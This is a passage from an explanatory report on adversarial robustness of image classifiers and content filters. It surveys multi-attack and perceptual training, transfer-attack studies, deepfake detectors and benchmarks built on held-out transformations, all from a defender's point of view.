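| l-infinity only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
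| spatial only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Robustness to one attack carried over poorly to others. Training on all four attacks helped, but the resulting network was much less robust to l-infinity attacks than a network specialised for them. Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet did at least as well against them as training on all four, and took a quarter of the time of the highest-loss method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it kept 32.5% accuracy against five unseen attacks combined, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l-infinity training.

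This is the best evidence here that robustness can extend to unfamiliar changes, but the method has two drawbacks for a defender facing a pirate. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 89.1% to 72.6%, which makes the test-set attack easier. The method also covers only changes that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw and colleagues say it is not meant to withstand adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that leave the true class intact. A border around a boxing match is also conspicuous, so the method does not cover it either.

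Later work has not solved this problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews multi-attack training, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles, and judges that all of them bring limited gains.

For large vision models, *Elytra* (2025) tests an approach that needs less computation, in which the defender trains a small set of additional weights on examples of one attack and adds this patch to the finished model. The patch can defend against that attack, but according to the paper, a deployed model needs robustness against a range of attacks, which a single patch does not provide.

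### When the attacker's data and model differ

Most of these tests give the attacker full access to the defended network. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training helps when the attacker works from a different model or different data. They trained 240 networks for each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the source of the images, the network design, the balance between the classes and the training method. They computed seven of their 13 attacks on a substitute network. The other six were simple changes such as blur, inverted colours or a black rectangle over part of the picture.

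If an attack's success rate is $s_0$ against the ordinary network and $s_1$ against the defended one, the benefit of the defence is

$$\frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0}$$

The benefit was negative in 20.53% of assessments, meaning that adversarial training had made the network more vulnerable. This figure overstates the harm, because nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded at most 20% of the time before training. If training raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 3%, the formula gives −50%, although only one more image in a hundred is affected. Against the strongest attacks, training rarely increased vulnerability, and when it did, the average loss was under 3%.

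Marchiori and colleagues found that failures were concentrated where attacker and defender differed. Pairs that differed in both network design and class balance accounted for 32% of the failures, and exact matches for only 1.6%. Part of this gap arises because the study included more mismatched pairs, which made up a quarter of all pairs, than exact matches, which made up about 4%. After adjusting for this, training backfired in roughly 26% of the mismatched cases and 8% of the matched ones.

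The breakdown of failures covers only the seven computed attacks, so it doesn't show how often training backfired against blur or a black box. Training on the simple changes gave modest but fairly consistent protection against weak attacks and did poorly against strong ones. A method that generated increasingly strong attacks during training showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tuned attacks to keep the SSIM at 0.4 or above, which excludes many changes that a pirate could use.

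A change of data can undo the benefit entirely. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the same approach to five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained the detectors on two attacks, tested them on a third, and repeated the test on faces from another collection. All three attacks stayed within an l-infinity limit of 9/255. The table gives the average success rates, before and after this training, of attacks computed on the same network design.

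| Attack left out of training | Familiar collection, before | After | New collection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| fast gradient sign method | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| FPBA, which also alters frequency patterns | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |

Robustness carried over well to the unseen attack when the detectors were tested on the familiar collection, but all three attacks became more successful on the new one. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the traces of particular attacks on particular images. The new collection is the more realistic test because someone who posts a deepfake chooses the face and the software.

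Results like these give more reason to ask whether a system needs a robust model at all. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that many threats don't justify making the model robust, because an attack is unlikely or a defence outside the model works better.

### Testing on changes left out of training

For systems that need a defense, Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing on families of content-preserving transformations that the defender held out of training. This test can't show that a model is secure, but its result is reliable because it only requires counting errors on a fixed set of images, such as rotated pictures, without searching for the worst change.

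Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark on a similar principle. It holds out six attacks: l1 noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow and a patterned texture. For each attack $A$, the score compares the model's accuracy at six strengths with the best accuracy that training against that attack achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

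Here Acc is the model's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy from specialised training, so a model that scores 100 does as well as specialised ones. The table shows some results for the 100-class subset of ImageNet, with l-infinity limits given in brightness levels.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l-infinity | Mean score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
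| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small changes, with a limit of 4, tripled the mean score on the held-out attacks. Raising the limit further improved the l-infinity score but lowered the held-out score, so a developer who looked only at the standard l-infinity benchmark would have chosen a network less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

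Kang and colleagues tested several distortion strengths because results at a single strength can be misleading. One network trained against l2 noise seemed to resist mild elastic warping but failed when the warping was stronger. Borji similarly suggests plotting accuracy against the strength of the change, up to strengths where the change is clearly visible, as psychologists do for human perception.

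Two more recent studies test networks on held-out corruptions that are random, which makes them easier than the fog and snow in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 pretrained networks, trained them further against l-infinity changes of 4/255, and tested them on l1 and l2 attacks and on 11 common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. Networks pretrained on captioned images, as CLIP is, also looked promising, though no network in the study had more than about 90 million parameters. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model and reports better accuracy on unseen corruptions than other adversarial training methods.

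The main objection to held-out transformations, which Gilmer and colleagues raise themselves, is that random changes affect a model less than changes an attacker has searched for, and training on random changes protects it less than training on searched ones. Kang and colleagues found that heavy random snowfall barely affected a classifier, while lighter snow with optimised flakes produced confident errors. A model could therefore pass a test with random snow and still fail against an attacker who can choose where the flakes go.

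How much this matters depends on the number of parameters the attacker can adjust. Rotations and shifts have so few that random guessing works well, but one guess isn't enough. In ImageNet tests by Engstrom and colleagues, the network was twice as accurate against one random rotation and shift per picture as against an attacker who tried every combination in a grid.

An evaluator can correct for this by counting a picture as safe only if the model withstands several tries. For a content filter, the natural choice is the number of flagged uploads the platform allows before it closes an account. If it allows ten, the evaluator would draw ten transformations per picture and count any miss as a failure. For fog, snow and other changes with many parameters, the evaluator would need to run a search, using only the model's decisions if a real attacker would see nothing else.

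Even this improved test covers only the families of transformations that someone thought to include. A failure on a held-out family is conclusive evidence of a weakness, because a pirate can use the same transformation. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, since the pirate can also combine a crop with a border and a colour change, or film the screen at an angle.
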